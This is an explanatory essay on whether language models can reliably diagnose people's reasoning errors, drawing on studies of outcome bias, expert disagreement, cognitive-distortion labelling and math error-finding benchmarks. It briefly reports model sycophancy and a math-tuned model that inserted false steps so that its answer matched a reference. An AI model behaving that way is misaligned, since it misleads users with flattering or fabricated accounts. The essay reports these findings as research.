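# Can language models reliably diagnose a person's reasoning errors?

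## What a diagnosis of a reasoning error claims

A reasoning error is a faulty step from evidence to conclusion. A diagnosis is a claim about what caused the error, and often also about what the person tends to do. Teachers, psychologists and coaches have long offered such diagnoses. People now also ask for them from language models, which are AI systems trained on text, such as those behind chatbots. The models often reply with the name of a cognitive bias, which is a systematic tendency to err in one direction.

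Suppose a person planning a project gives it an 80% chance of finishing on time, and it finishes late. They describe this to a chatbot and ask what went wrong in their thinking. The chatbot answers that they showed "optimism bias".

That short answer contains four claims: the person made an error, the error was in the forecast, a pull towards the hopeful view caused it, and the person tends to do this. Each claim needs different evidence, so someone could have grounds to accept the first but not the rest.

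### Was there an error?

An 80% forecast of on-time completion leaves a 20% chance of finishing late. Someone who makes five independent, perfectly judged forecasts of 80% has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one project run late (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). So the late finish does not by itself establish even the first claim. Evidence of an error would have to come from what the person could have known on the day of the forecast, such as that nine of their last ten similar projects ran late, or that the plan left out a safety inspection everyone knew was coming.

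A late finish is still some evidence that the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose half of all such forecasts are sound, with a true 80% chance of finishing on time, and half are too optimistic, with a true chance of 50%. Sound forecasts are then followed by a late finish 20% of the time and overly optimistic ones 50% of the time, so one late finish raises the probability that the forecast was too optimistic from 50% to 71%. These numbers are invented and the result depends on them, but in this example a late finish is grounds only for suspicion, because there is still a 29% chance that the forecast was sound.

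Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, worked out when an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. A judge who lacks "actor information", the facts that only the decision maker had at the time, can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the odds looked bad beforehand. But if the judge has everything the decision maker had, the result adds no further evidence about the decision.

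People tend to rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know the odds were the same. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the stated odds were the same. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). This outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which is seeing an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The students were told the probabilities, and the patient's death still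 affected their ratings of the decision.

### Where it lay, what caused it, and whether it will recur

A person reaches a figure like 80% in several steps. They list the tasks, estimate how long each will take, add time for interruptions and turn the result into a probability. The mistake could be in any of these steps. It could also have come after the forecast, if the person dismissed a supplier's warning in the second week or took on other work halfway through. In that case the 80% was reasonable and "optimism bias" is the wrong diagnosis. To locate the error, a judge needs a record of how the person reached the number and what they did next, preferably one written before the project ran late.

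The cause is harder to establish. One well-studied candidate is the planning fallacy, a bias (not a fallacy in the logician's sense) in which people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 78 students to predict when they would finish a school project and to say their thoughts aloud as they did so. The students were on average 83.5% certain of finishing by the predicted time, but only 43.6% did. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap of that size across a whole group.

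The planning fallacy remains a plausible explanation for any one of the late students, but the recordings did not help to tell which of them it applied to. About 71% of the students' thoughts concerned their plans for the project and only 7% concerned past experience, as one would expect from the planning fallacy. But the students who finished on time had mentioned the past hardly more often than those who finished late, and the difference could have been due to chance. Buehler and colleagues consider this an inadequate test because so few students mentioned the past at all. Even so, a reader looking for signs of the planning fallacy would have found them in the transcripts of punctual and late students alike.

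The same researchers tested a possible cause in an experiment. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment and randomly divided them into three groups. The control group only predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how their earlier assignments had gone. The third group did the same, and also described how this assignment might end up finishing at their usual time. In the control group, 29% finished by their predicted date, compared with 38% of the second group and 60% of the third. The control group's predictions were 1.3 days too early on average, while the third group's were only 0.1 days too early. Because the groups were random, this is good evidence that failing to connect past experience with the present task is part of what makes such forecasts too hopeful.

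The experiment provides evidence about groups, though. Nobody can rerun one person's forecast with the suspected cause removed, so a causal claim about an individual always relies on what happened to other people. Connecting past to present also didn't make the individual predictions more accurate. Students who did so missed the right date by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for the control group. The difference was that their misses fell on both sides of the right date.

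The deadline also affected the students' predictions. The average prediction was 3.9 days among the half who had one week to do the assignment and 7.9 days among the half who had two. Yet only 4% mentioned the deadline when they wrote down what they had been thinking. A diagnosis based on a person's own account of their thinking can completely miss a cause this large.

Showing that the person tends to be optimistic requires a series of their forecasts, and the late project is only one data point. With a series, someone could check the person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The group results make it more likely that any given person is optimistic about deadlines, but they do not show how optimistic this person is, or whether the optimism extends to budgets or exam marks.

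### Other explanations for the same late project

"Optimism bias" competes with several other accounts of what happened, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | How it would produce the late project | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | The person's forecasts lean early on project after project | A run of past forecasts that miss mostly in one direction |
| Misconception (a wrong underlying idea) | The person believes that three stages with an 80% chance each give the whole project an 80% chance; if the stages are independent and all must be on time, the real figure is 51% | The same mistake on a new problem of the same form |
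| Slip (a one-off mistake in a method the person understands) | The person copies a 12-day delivery time as 2 days | The person spots it on rereading and does not repeat it |
| Logical fallacy | "Projects that finish on time have detailed plans. This one has a detailed plan. So it will finish on time." | The argument as written |
| Bad luck | The 80% was a fair reading of the facts, and the one-in-five event came up | The facts available on the day of the forecast |

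The distinction between misconceptions and slips is familiar from teaching. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) applies it to school mathematics as "conceptual gap" and "procedural slip". A pupil who believes that zero times a number gives that number has a conceptual gap, while one who chooses the right method but gets the arithmetic wrong has made a procedural slip.

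A logical fallacy is the easiest of these to find in a text, because it is a flaw in the written argument. Many biases can't be identified from the text alone. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tests whether language models can find the passages in news articles that are likely to trigger a bias in a reader. It leaves out confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, because that depends on what the particular reader believes. The 80% forecast has the same problem, since a hopeful person and a careful person can both write "80%".

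More than one explanation can also fit the same errors. The three-stage misconception in the table always pushes the forecast too high, so a record of that person's forecasts would look exactly like optimism. But the person needs a rule for combining probabilities, and advice to be less hopeful would not correct the misconception.

### What a language model has to work with

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers pre-train a language model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, from which it learns patterns. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. The finished model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The sort of text that models learn from contains many accounts of late projects, overconfident planners and optimism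 bias, so a story with a high forecast and a late finish makes "optimism bias" a likely continuation, whether or not it is true of the person who wrote the story. Rewarding preferred answers also risks sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

A model can also easily produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered straight away said "sugar cube" and then matched its answer to the riddle line by line, explaining that the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, compared several candidates and reached the right one, a coffee bean. Intermediate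 steps help, and current models reason far better than those of a few years ago. But the riddle contained all the information needed to solve it, and more reasoning cannot recover the facts that the user left out of the message about the late project.

The model lacks nearly all of what Baron and Hershey call actor information. It has no access to thoughts that the person did not write down, such as a worry about the supplier that they considered and dismissed for good reason. It also lacks the options they rejected, and the plan they gave an 80% chance may have been the cautious choice next to a faster one. Unless the user supplies them or the product has stored them from earlier conversations, the person's other decisions are missing too, including the forecasts that came true. The person wrote the account that the model does receive after the project ran late. Even a full transcript would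 be incomplete, since Cohn and colleagues point out that a transcript of a tutoring session omits the pupil's tone of voice, gestures, written work and screen.

### How researchers score a diagnosis

Researchers test diagnoses, whether from people or models, for reliability and validity. Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgements of the same case agree, and validity is how accurately a judgement describes the case. Judgements can be reliable without being valid, since two judges who share a prejudice can consistently agree on the wrong diagnosis.

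The usual measure of agreement between two judges is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each judged at random at their own usual rate. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two judges each read 100 accounts of decisions, each marks 50 as biased, and they agree on 70. By chance they would both say "biased" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "not biased" in another 25%, so pₑ = 0.50. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. In this example, each judge marks as "not biased" 15 of the 50 accounts that the other marks as biased.

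Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when a verdict is rare. The two people who labelled the news articles for Fettach and De Bie agreed on 45 out of 50 (90%) about whether the text appealed to the bandwagon effect, the pull of what many others believe. But because both almost always answered "no", chance alone would have produced 87% agreement, and kappa was only 0.23. The words researchers use to describe kappa values are conventions. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, lists two published scales, and a kappa of 0.55 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other.

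Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with human labels. Cohn and colleagues had two researchers independently label 100 moments from online mathematics lessons at which a pupil had run into difficulty. The two disagreed on 29 of them (κ = 0.59), then settled each dispute by rereading the transcript and the written rules, without seeing any model's answer. Three models from different companies agreed only moderately with the final labels (κ = 0.52 to 0.60) but more closely with one another (κ = 0.76 to 0.78). When one recording broke off in the middle of a pupil's answer, the researchers declined to make a diagnosis, but all three models reported a conceptual gap. Someone who had consulted only the models would have taken their agreement as confirmation. The human labels may also be wrong, given how often the two researchers first disagreed, so a low score can reflect errors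 in the labels as well as errors by the model.

Kappa treats the two judges alike. When one side is the answer key, researchers often use F1 instead, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if few real cases are missed and few false ones reported:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A false alarm is an error reported where the reasoning was sound. Suppose 20 people out of 100 made a real error, and a model reports errors in 40 people, 15 of them correctly. It has 15 hits, 25 false alarms and 5 misses, so F1 = 30 / (30 + 25 + 5) = 0.50. This formula leaves out the people the model correctly cleared. The false-alarm rate is more informative for people who reasoned soundly, because it measures how many of them were wrongly diagnosed. Here it is 25 out of 80.

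F1 can also overstate a judge's skill when nearly every item contains what the judge is looking for. In Fettach and De Bie's test, 45 of the 50 articles repeated a claim in a way that could make it seem truer. The six models averaged an F1 of 0.89 at detecting this, lower than the 0.95 they would have scored by answering "yes" for every article.

Four of the 50 test articles contained no trigger for any of the nine biases, and they show how false alarms arise. In one of them, all six models flagged a sentence as authority bias because it attributed a fact to a public health agency. Naming an authority is an outward sign of that bias, but the sentence cited the agency as an ordinary source and did not use its standing in place of evidence. Finishing late after forecasting a high chance of finishing on time is likewise an outward sign of optimism bias, but it will happen after one in five sound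 forecasts of 80%.

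## How far human experts agree on the cause of an error

What a model's score means depends on how well people diagnose reasoning errors themselves. Medicine is a good field for testing this because doctors record how they reached a conclusion and often learn later whether it was right. Many expert guidelines also urge doctors to look for cognitive biases, according to *Clarifying the muddle*, which proposes a new taxonomy of biases in medicine. Some specialists review missed diagnoses and list the biases they find, a procedure that *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* calls a cognitive autopsy.

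### The same case with two endings

If biases are visible in a doctor's reasoning, physicians who know the common biases should find the same ones in the same case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested this with 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members they expected to know the subject well. Each physician read eight cases, each describing how a doctor investigated a patient's illness and reached a diagnosis, and picked the biases they saw from a list.

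The findings in each case could support more than one diagnosis. Each case also had two possible endings, in which the patient's outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was either correct or wrong. Each physician read half the cases with the first kind of ending and half with the second.

The physicians did not agree on which biases were present. Kappa for the individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. If each physician reported confirmation bias in 20% of cases, for example, a kappa of 0.044 would mean that when one physician reported it in a case, the chance that a second physician did too rose only from 20% to about 23.5%.

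Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer is "no", as with the bandwagon labels for news articles. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) avoids kappa for this reason. The physicians may well have agreed that many biases were absent, but they reported two or three biases per case on average, and their choices overlapped hardly more than expected by chance.

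The ending had a much clearer effect. Physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when it implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They reported each bias 73% to 125% more often when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. The ending also affected whether they thought there was an error. In *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, a review of the study on a medical education blog, Sherbino (a study co-author) and Frank report that 8% saw a diagnostic error when the outcome fitted the diagnosis and 60% when it did not.

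Zwaan and colleagues kept the doctor's reasoning the same in both versions of a case and changed only the ending, so the extra 1.7 biases that reviewers found came from knowing how the case turned out. The same pattern in real hospital records would be hard to interpret, because poor reasoning leads to more wrong diagnoses, and reviewers could be right to find more biases in those cases.

A wrong diagnosis could still be a fair reason to suspect a flaw that the workup doesn't mention, which is consistent with Baron and Hershey's argument about actor information. But in an ambiguous case, a wrong diagnosis is weak evidence of a flaw and even weaker evidence of a particular bias.

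Zwaan and colleagues attribute the effect to hindsight bias. According to Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, this bias also affects reviews of real cases. The physicians may also have marked the reasoning down just because the case ended badly, as Baron and Hershey's students did. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody asked the physicians how predictable the outcome had been. Hindsight bias is well established outside medicine. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it, and lists studies of court decisions, financial forecasts and accident investigations.

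*Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a letter about the study, criticises the assumption that failures must come from a different kind of thinking than successes do. A cognitive autopsy is open to this mistake because it starts from a failure. Its advocates reasonably object that most research on biases in medicine looks at one bias at a time, with little detail about the setting. A fuller record could help a reviewer find a possible flaw, but the reviewer would still need to check whether it was just as common in cases that went well.

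The study was small, and Sherbino and Frank list other limitations acknowledged in the paper, including cases that may have lacked detail and biases that the literature does not clearly define. The cases were also ambiguous. If a workup contained no strong bias, the physicians had little to agree on, and they might agree more on a glaring example. But ambiguity would not explain why they found twice as many biases when a case ended badly.

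### Seeing bias in other people

When two experts disagree about a case, each may conclude that the other is biased rather than that the case is difficult. The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, and called this the bias blind spot. They argue that this happens because people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, where a bias leaves few traces, but judge other people by what they do.

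The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* describes a related tendency. The further a peer's opinion is from someone's own, the more that person attributes the difference to bias rather than sound reasoning. The column argues that doctors do this too when they disagree about matters such as how often older women should have mammograms, and that the problem may be worst where objective data are lacking.

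This makes a diagnosis of bias hard to interpret, because it may reflect only the judge's disagreement with the person's conclusion. It also makes the person's own denial poor evidence, since someone who sincerely finds no bias in their own thinking would deny it whether or not they were biased.

### When researchers plant the bias

Experimenters can cause an error themselves, so that they don't have to rely on anyone's opinion about its cause. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) did this with availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely something is because it comes to mind easily. Their participants were 36 residents (doctors in specialist training), half in their first year and half in their second.

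The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled cases from the first round but had a different correct diagnosis. If availability bias affected the residents, they should have done worse on those four and given the earlier diagnosis too often.

The second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on cases that resembled one from the first round and 2.19 on the others. They gave the first-round diagnosis 1.44 times on average when they had seen the earlier case and 0.72 times when they had not. This comparison is good evidence that the earlier case caused some of the errors, because it shows how often residents make the same mistake without having seen that case.

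The result does not show which errors availability bias caused. If 100 second-year residents had all seen the earlier cases, at these rates they would give the tempting wrong diagnosis 144 times, but they would have given it about 72 times even without seeing those cases. All 144 answers would look the same. An expert who attributed every one to availability bias would be right about half the time, as would an expert who attributed none of them to it. A bias can therefore double the rate of an error across a group, yet blaming it for one person's error would be right only about half the time.

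That half is a rough figure, because the averages come from 18 people and have wide margins of error. The calculation also assumes that seeing the earlier case never steers anyone away from the wrong answer. This may be wrong, since the first-year residents did better on the lookalike cases (2.03) than on the others (1.42), so the earlier cases seem to have helped them. An expert who knew that a resident had just seen a similar patient would still have to work out whether this had helped or hurt.

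Mamede and colleagues then asked the residents to go back over the lookalike cases systematically. The second-years' score rose from 1.55 to 2.03, but the first-years, who had shown no availability bias, also improved, from 2.03 to 2.31. The second-years' improvement therefore doesn't establish that hasty, biased judgement had caused their errors. More generally, someone whose advice to slow down helps may still be wrong about the cause of the error.

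A larger experiment did not produce the bias. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used the same method with 117 residents at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States. They randomly divided the residents into two groups and showed each group different cases in the first round, such as pneumonia for one and Hodgkin's lymphoma for the other. All the residents then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled cases the first group had seen and the other four resembled cases the second group had seen, so each group served as a control for the other.

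The researchers would call an answer a bias error only if residents gave it significantly more often after seeing the earlier case than without having seen it. Otherwise, the answer might just be a reasonable guess from the symptoms. The difference was not significant, so they combined the suspected bias errors with all the other errors. They could not say why the method had failed, but suggested that their cases had so many possible diagnoses that the residents thought about them more analytically. The study also fell slightly short of its planned 128 participants, and it included residents from all six years of training.

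Some of the residents had seen a case and then wrongly given its diagnosis to a similar patient. These errors would look like clear examples of availability bias to a reviewer who had only the residents' files. The reviewer would also need the control group's answers to see that there was no good evidence of that bias.

### Distorted thinking in therapy texts

Psychotherapy has produced many more human labels. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice "cognitive distortions", which are habits of negatively biased or faulty thinking. "Mind reading", for example, is assuming without evidence that others think badly of you. Researchers who want software to detect these distortions need people to label examples first. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that annotators often disagreed,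 especially if they lacked expertise.

In *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, Shreevastava and Foltz (2021) had annotators label 3,000 questions that people had sent to therapists. For each question, the annotators chose one of ten distortions or "no distortion", and could add a second distortion if they found it too hard to pick a dominant one. Two annotators labelled about 730 of the same questions. They agreed on whether the thinking was distorted at all for 61% of these, and on the dominant label for 33.7%, or about 40% when second choices counted too.

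These percentages are not corrected for chance. Overall, the annotators marked 39.2% of the questions as undistorted. If both used that rate, they would agree on whether there was a distortion 52% of the time by chance alone, so 61% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.18. The estimated kappa for the type of distortion is also about 0.18, assuming they used all ten types equally often.

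Clinicians who had more context agreed more closely. Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges*, used 7,436 text messages from 39 patients with serious mental illness. A licensed counsellor and a psychologist, both experienced with such patients, labelled the messages in the context of the full conversation, with about a fifth labelled by both. On the shared messages, their kappa was 0.53 for whether a message contained any distortion. For the five named types, it ranged from 0.33 for mental filtering (focusing on one detail and ignoring the rest) to 0.53 for jumping to conclusions. It was 0.01 for a sixth category, which covered other distortions and incoherent messages.

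Even these experienced clinicians agreed only moderately on whether something was wrong, and less on most of the specific labels. They disagreed partly because the categories overlap. Shreevastava and Foltz note that one message can contain several distortions and that psychologists themselves sometimes group two types as one.

The rest is harder to fix because the text often lacks the necessary facts. Lybarger and colleagues give "My family thinks I have no talents" as an example of jumping to conclusions, but if the family has said so repeatedly, the patient is reporting a fact. Shreevastava and Foltz could not check what people said about their lives, and they point out that a patient's description of a situation may be distorted.

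### Would training and clearer definitions help?

Perhaps the experts disagreed because nobody had taught them to use the labels the same way. Lybarger and colleagues evidently thought this was part of the problem, since they were expanding their guidelines and training their annotators more. Sage and colleagues also blame inconsistent definitions. For instance, some studies treat "jumping to conclusions" as one distortion, while others split it into mind reading and fortune telling.

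Some projects report much better agreement. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), annotators labelled distortions in emotional support conversations with an overall kappa of 0.73. They agreed most on types that people tend to express in recognisable words, such as "labelling" (0.82), which includes calling oneself a loser. They agreed less on types that required more interpretation, such as overgeneralisation (0.66) and "should statements" (0.62). Shreevastava and Foltz found that the messages their annotators labelled as "should statements" contained fewer words like "should" and "must" than average. One of these messages was about a person who felt they were wasting their time while others their age were busy with jobs.

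Clinicians can also do well when the text clearly expresses what they are looking for. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), nine clinicians read 576 replies, each written to express one of six beliefs, and tried to identify the belief. About four in five of their answers were correct, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. But the best clinician matched the answer key 97.6% of the time and the worst only 66.0%, even though these replies, unlike real accounts of late projects and missed diagnoses, were written to have a right answer.

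Other gains in agreement are less impressive than they look. For *Signs of Struggle* (2025), two annotators labelled 100 posts from a Dutch forum for young people, using a definition of cognitive distortions and descriptions of ten common types with examples. Their kappa was 0.52 when they worked independently and 0.88 after they tried to reach a consensus. The increase shows that they could settle differences by talking, but not that they would agree on the next 100 posts. According to Sage and colleagues, other researchers keep only the examples on which annotators agree completely. This makes the labels more consistent by removing borderline cases, which are common in real life.

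New annotators may also not share the understanding that experienced ones have developed. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) concerns a different but similarly subjective task, identifying stigma in online posts. Three experienced annotators reached 0.62 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that is less sensitive than kappa to rare categories. In the next round, which included a new annotator, agreement fell to 0.22, though part of the drop may be due to harder posts.

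*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against relying on definitions alone. Three psychology experts received the same written descriptions of ten distortions and 101 questions from Shreevastava and Foltz's collection. The set was unusually hard because the researchers picked questions on which the original human label differed from one given by the language model GPT-4. For each question, the experts said whether they agreed with the human label, GPT-4's label, both or neither. Kappa among the three was 0.20. One pair reached 0.44, but the third expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for the other two.

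Sharma and colleagues found that many of the questions that divided the experts described events or feelings without saying what the person had thought. A therapist would normally ask about those thoughts before naming a distortion. Better definitions of the distortions can't supply that missing information.

Experts who follow the same rulebook can also agree on the wrong cause. Suppose physicians reviewing cases had to mark confirmation bias whenever a doctor ordered no test that could have disproved the first diagnosis. They could apply that rule consistently, but if a doctor had skipped the test because the patient was too frail for it, they would all make the same mistake. Training and definitions resolve disagreements about what a label means, but they help much less with disagreements about what someone was thinking.

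### What this means for scoring a model

Shreevastava and Foltz's figures give a sense of how far errors in the human labels can distort a model's score. Suppose that every question has a right answer, that the two annotators are equally accurate, and that they make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.61, so a ≈ 0.73

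Under these assumptions, a perfect model would match one annotator's verdicts on whether the thinking was distorted only 73% of the time. A model that was right 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the annotator's, would match 64%, just nine percentage points lower. If the annotators shared some of their mistakes, they would be right less than 73% of the time, because shared mistakes also count as agreement. Shreevastava and Foltz's annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, which may have improved the final labels, but only about a quarter of the questions had two annotators.

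A model can also score higher than a perfect judge would by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. This makes one of Lybarger and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Their small model, trained on the clinicians' labels, detected distorted messages with an F1 of 0.73, while one clinician's labels, scored against the other's, reached only 0.65. The model may have detected real signs of distorted thinking that one clinician or the other missed, or it may equally have learned what these two clinicians tended to mark. Sage and colleagues recommend reporting human agreement alongside a model's score, and warn that apparent progress may come from fitting noise in the labels.

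Replacing the human labels with a model's does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on each question and found that it agreed with itself (kappa = 0.78) far more than their experts agreed with one another. But when those experts compared GPT-4's labels with the original human ones, they showed no clear preference for either, so there was no evidence that its more consistent diagnoses were also more valid.

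If physicians know how a case ended when they label it, hindsight bias can also enter the labels used to score models. A model that reports twice as many biases after a bad outcome will then score better than one that judges the reasoning alone. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the outcome from the physicians.

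## Telling a real error from sound reasoning

Explaining an error requires first establishing that it exists and locating it. Experts often disagree on both points when they read about a doctor's decisions or a client's thoughts. Errors are easier to establish in mathematics, because a step in a calculation is right or wrong whatever the reader thinks of the person who wrote it. Researchers can therefore score a model against an answer key that is seldom disputed.

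### Finding the first wrong step

Finding an error is a different skill from correcting it. According to Theron's *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Tyen and colleagues (2024) showed that models could correct a reasoning mistake when told which step it was in, but could not find the step themselves.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether seeing a correct solution would help models find errors. They gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the first wrong step. One dataset had 1,002 solutions to school word problems, with about six steps each, and the other had 2,077 solutions to harder problems, with about 13 steps each. The researchers call these "student solutions", although language models wrote most of them.

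Each model looked for the error under three conditions. In the first, it was given only the problem and the flawed solution. In the second, it was also given a correct reference solution. In the third, it first used the reference to correct the student's solution, keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible, and then looked for the error with the corrected version available. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right step.

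| Model | Easier: no reference | Easier: reference | Easier: corrected version | Harder: no reference | Harder: reference | Harder: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 43% | 50% | 61% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49% | 58% | 64% | 24% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
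| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| Random guess | 18% | | | 10% | | |

Seeing a correct reference solution helped most of the models, but the best ones still missed the step in more than a third of the easier cases and half of the harder ones. A reference often takes a different route from the student. In one example, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown, while the reference took three steps without one. A corrected version of the student's solution kept the student's route, which made it easier to see that the student had never worked out the total number of kitchens in a space station. On the easier problems, the corrected version helped the weakest model by 12 percentage points more than the reference did. The strongest models gained almost nothing more on those problems, though most gained a few points on the harder ones.

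Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for mathematics, did much worse on the easier problems with help than without it. When it wrote a corrected version, it often left the student's mistake in place and added false steps later so that the final answer matched the reference. It could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In one example, a model correctly reached 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get the required 36. This is not a mistake that a student would plausibly make. A person who tells a chatbot only that their answer was wrong, or that their project ran late, also gives it an outcome without the steps that led to it.

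### Have newer models improved?

Models now solve far harder problems than they did in 2025, and on some tests they have become much better at finding errors. Theron needed a model to mark mistakes in thousands of solutions, so he first tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 that people had already checked, marking the first wrong step in each flawed one. The model also had a reference solution. It identified the right step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and came within one step in 94. It found no error in 97 of the 100 sound solutions.

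The problems come from the same two collections that Srivatsa and colleagues used, where GPT-4o scored 64% and 44% with a reference. The solutions were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests real progress.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars found in bridges and roofs. The researchers gave the models worked solutions with one planted error and asked whether the work was correct. The models both noticed the error and named its step in 90.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. However, one type of error was always in step 1 and the other was nearly always in step 2, so a model could do well at naming the step by guessing an early one. The solutions were also neatly typed and numbered, with at most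 one error each.

*The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) reports that 11 models that can read images answered questions about real pupils' mathematics work less accurately when the work contained errors. Most of the gap came from questions that only asked what was on the page. A model that misreads flawed work is likely to have trouble finding the error in it.

It is less clear how much a model's ability to check someone else's solution depends on its ability to solve the problem. Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. In the truss study, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.5% of the problems but found 91.4% of one type of planted error. But *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports a strong link. On harder problems, GPT-5 judged 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the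 problem itself and 24.6% when it had not.

There are two reasons to doubt that result. Zhang and colleagues counted accepting a sound solution as a correct judgement, and their models accepted 73% to 97% of sound solutions but found the first error in 5% to 10% of flawed ones. If the problems GPT-5 could solve came with sound solutions more often, that alone would raise its score on them. The scores for finding errors are also probably too low, because the answer key numbers the steps from zero. In one case, GPT-4 identified the same false claim as the human annotator but called it step 3 instead of step 2.

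Ordinary arguments don't come in numbered steps, and even experts find it hard to say where they go wrong. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, had two experts mark fallacies in 1,440 Italian social media posts. After about 380 hours of work, including discussion after each round, the experts' agreement on which words contained a fallacy was 0.62, corrected for chance. Agreement fell only to 0.54 when the type of fallacy also had to match, so most of the disagreement was about location. For arguments like these, there may be no single right answer to score a model against.

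### Valid arguments that resemble fallacies

A model that finds every error is of little use if it also reports errors in sound reasoning. Researchers usually measure these false alarms with texts that contain no fallacy. Singh, Pathak and Singh argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) that these texts are too easy. They sampled 183 of them from four collections and found only three valid arguments that had the same form as a fallacy. Many of the others were bare opinions, off-topic remarks or arguments of an unrelated kind. A model could do well on them even if it treated every appeal to an expert as a fallacy.

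A fallacy often has the same form as a good argument. "An expert says this, so it is probably true" is reasonable if the person is an expert on the subject, as when an argument about the climate cites a climatologist rather than a talk-show host.

Singh and colleagues used this idea to build a harder test. They started with news comments that each contained one of eight types of fallacy. For each comment, they had a language model write a new, valid argument on the same topic, with the same form and a similar length. A second model from a different developer discarded arguments that did not have the intended form, which left 655. Three people checked a sample of 72, including some based on a second collection, and confirmed 67 as valid.

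The researchers then tested a classifier, a small language model trained only to sort comments into the eight fallacies or "none". It flagged a fallacy in 16.6% of ordinary comments that had none, and in 58.9% of the new valid arguments. It also flagged 30 of the 53 new arguments in the main collection that people had confirmed as valid, so flaws in the new arguments do not explain the higher rate.

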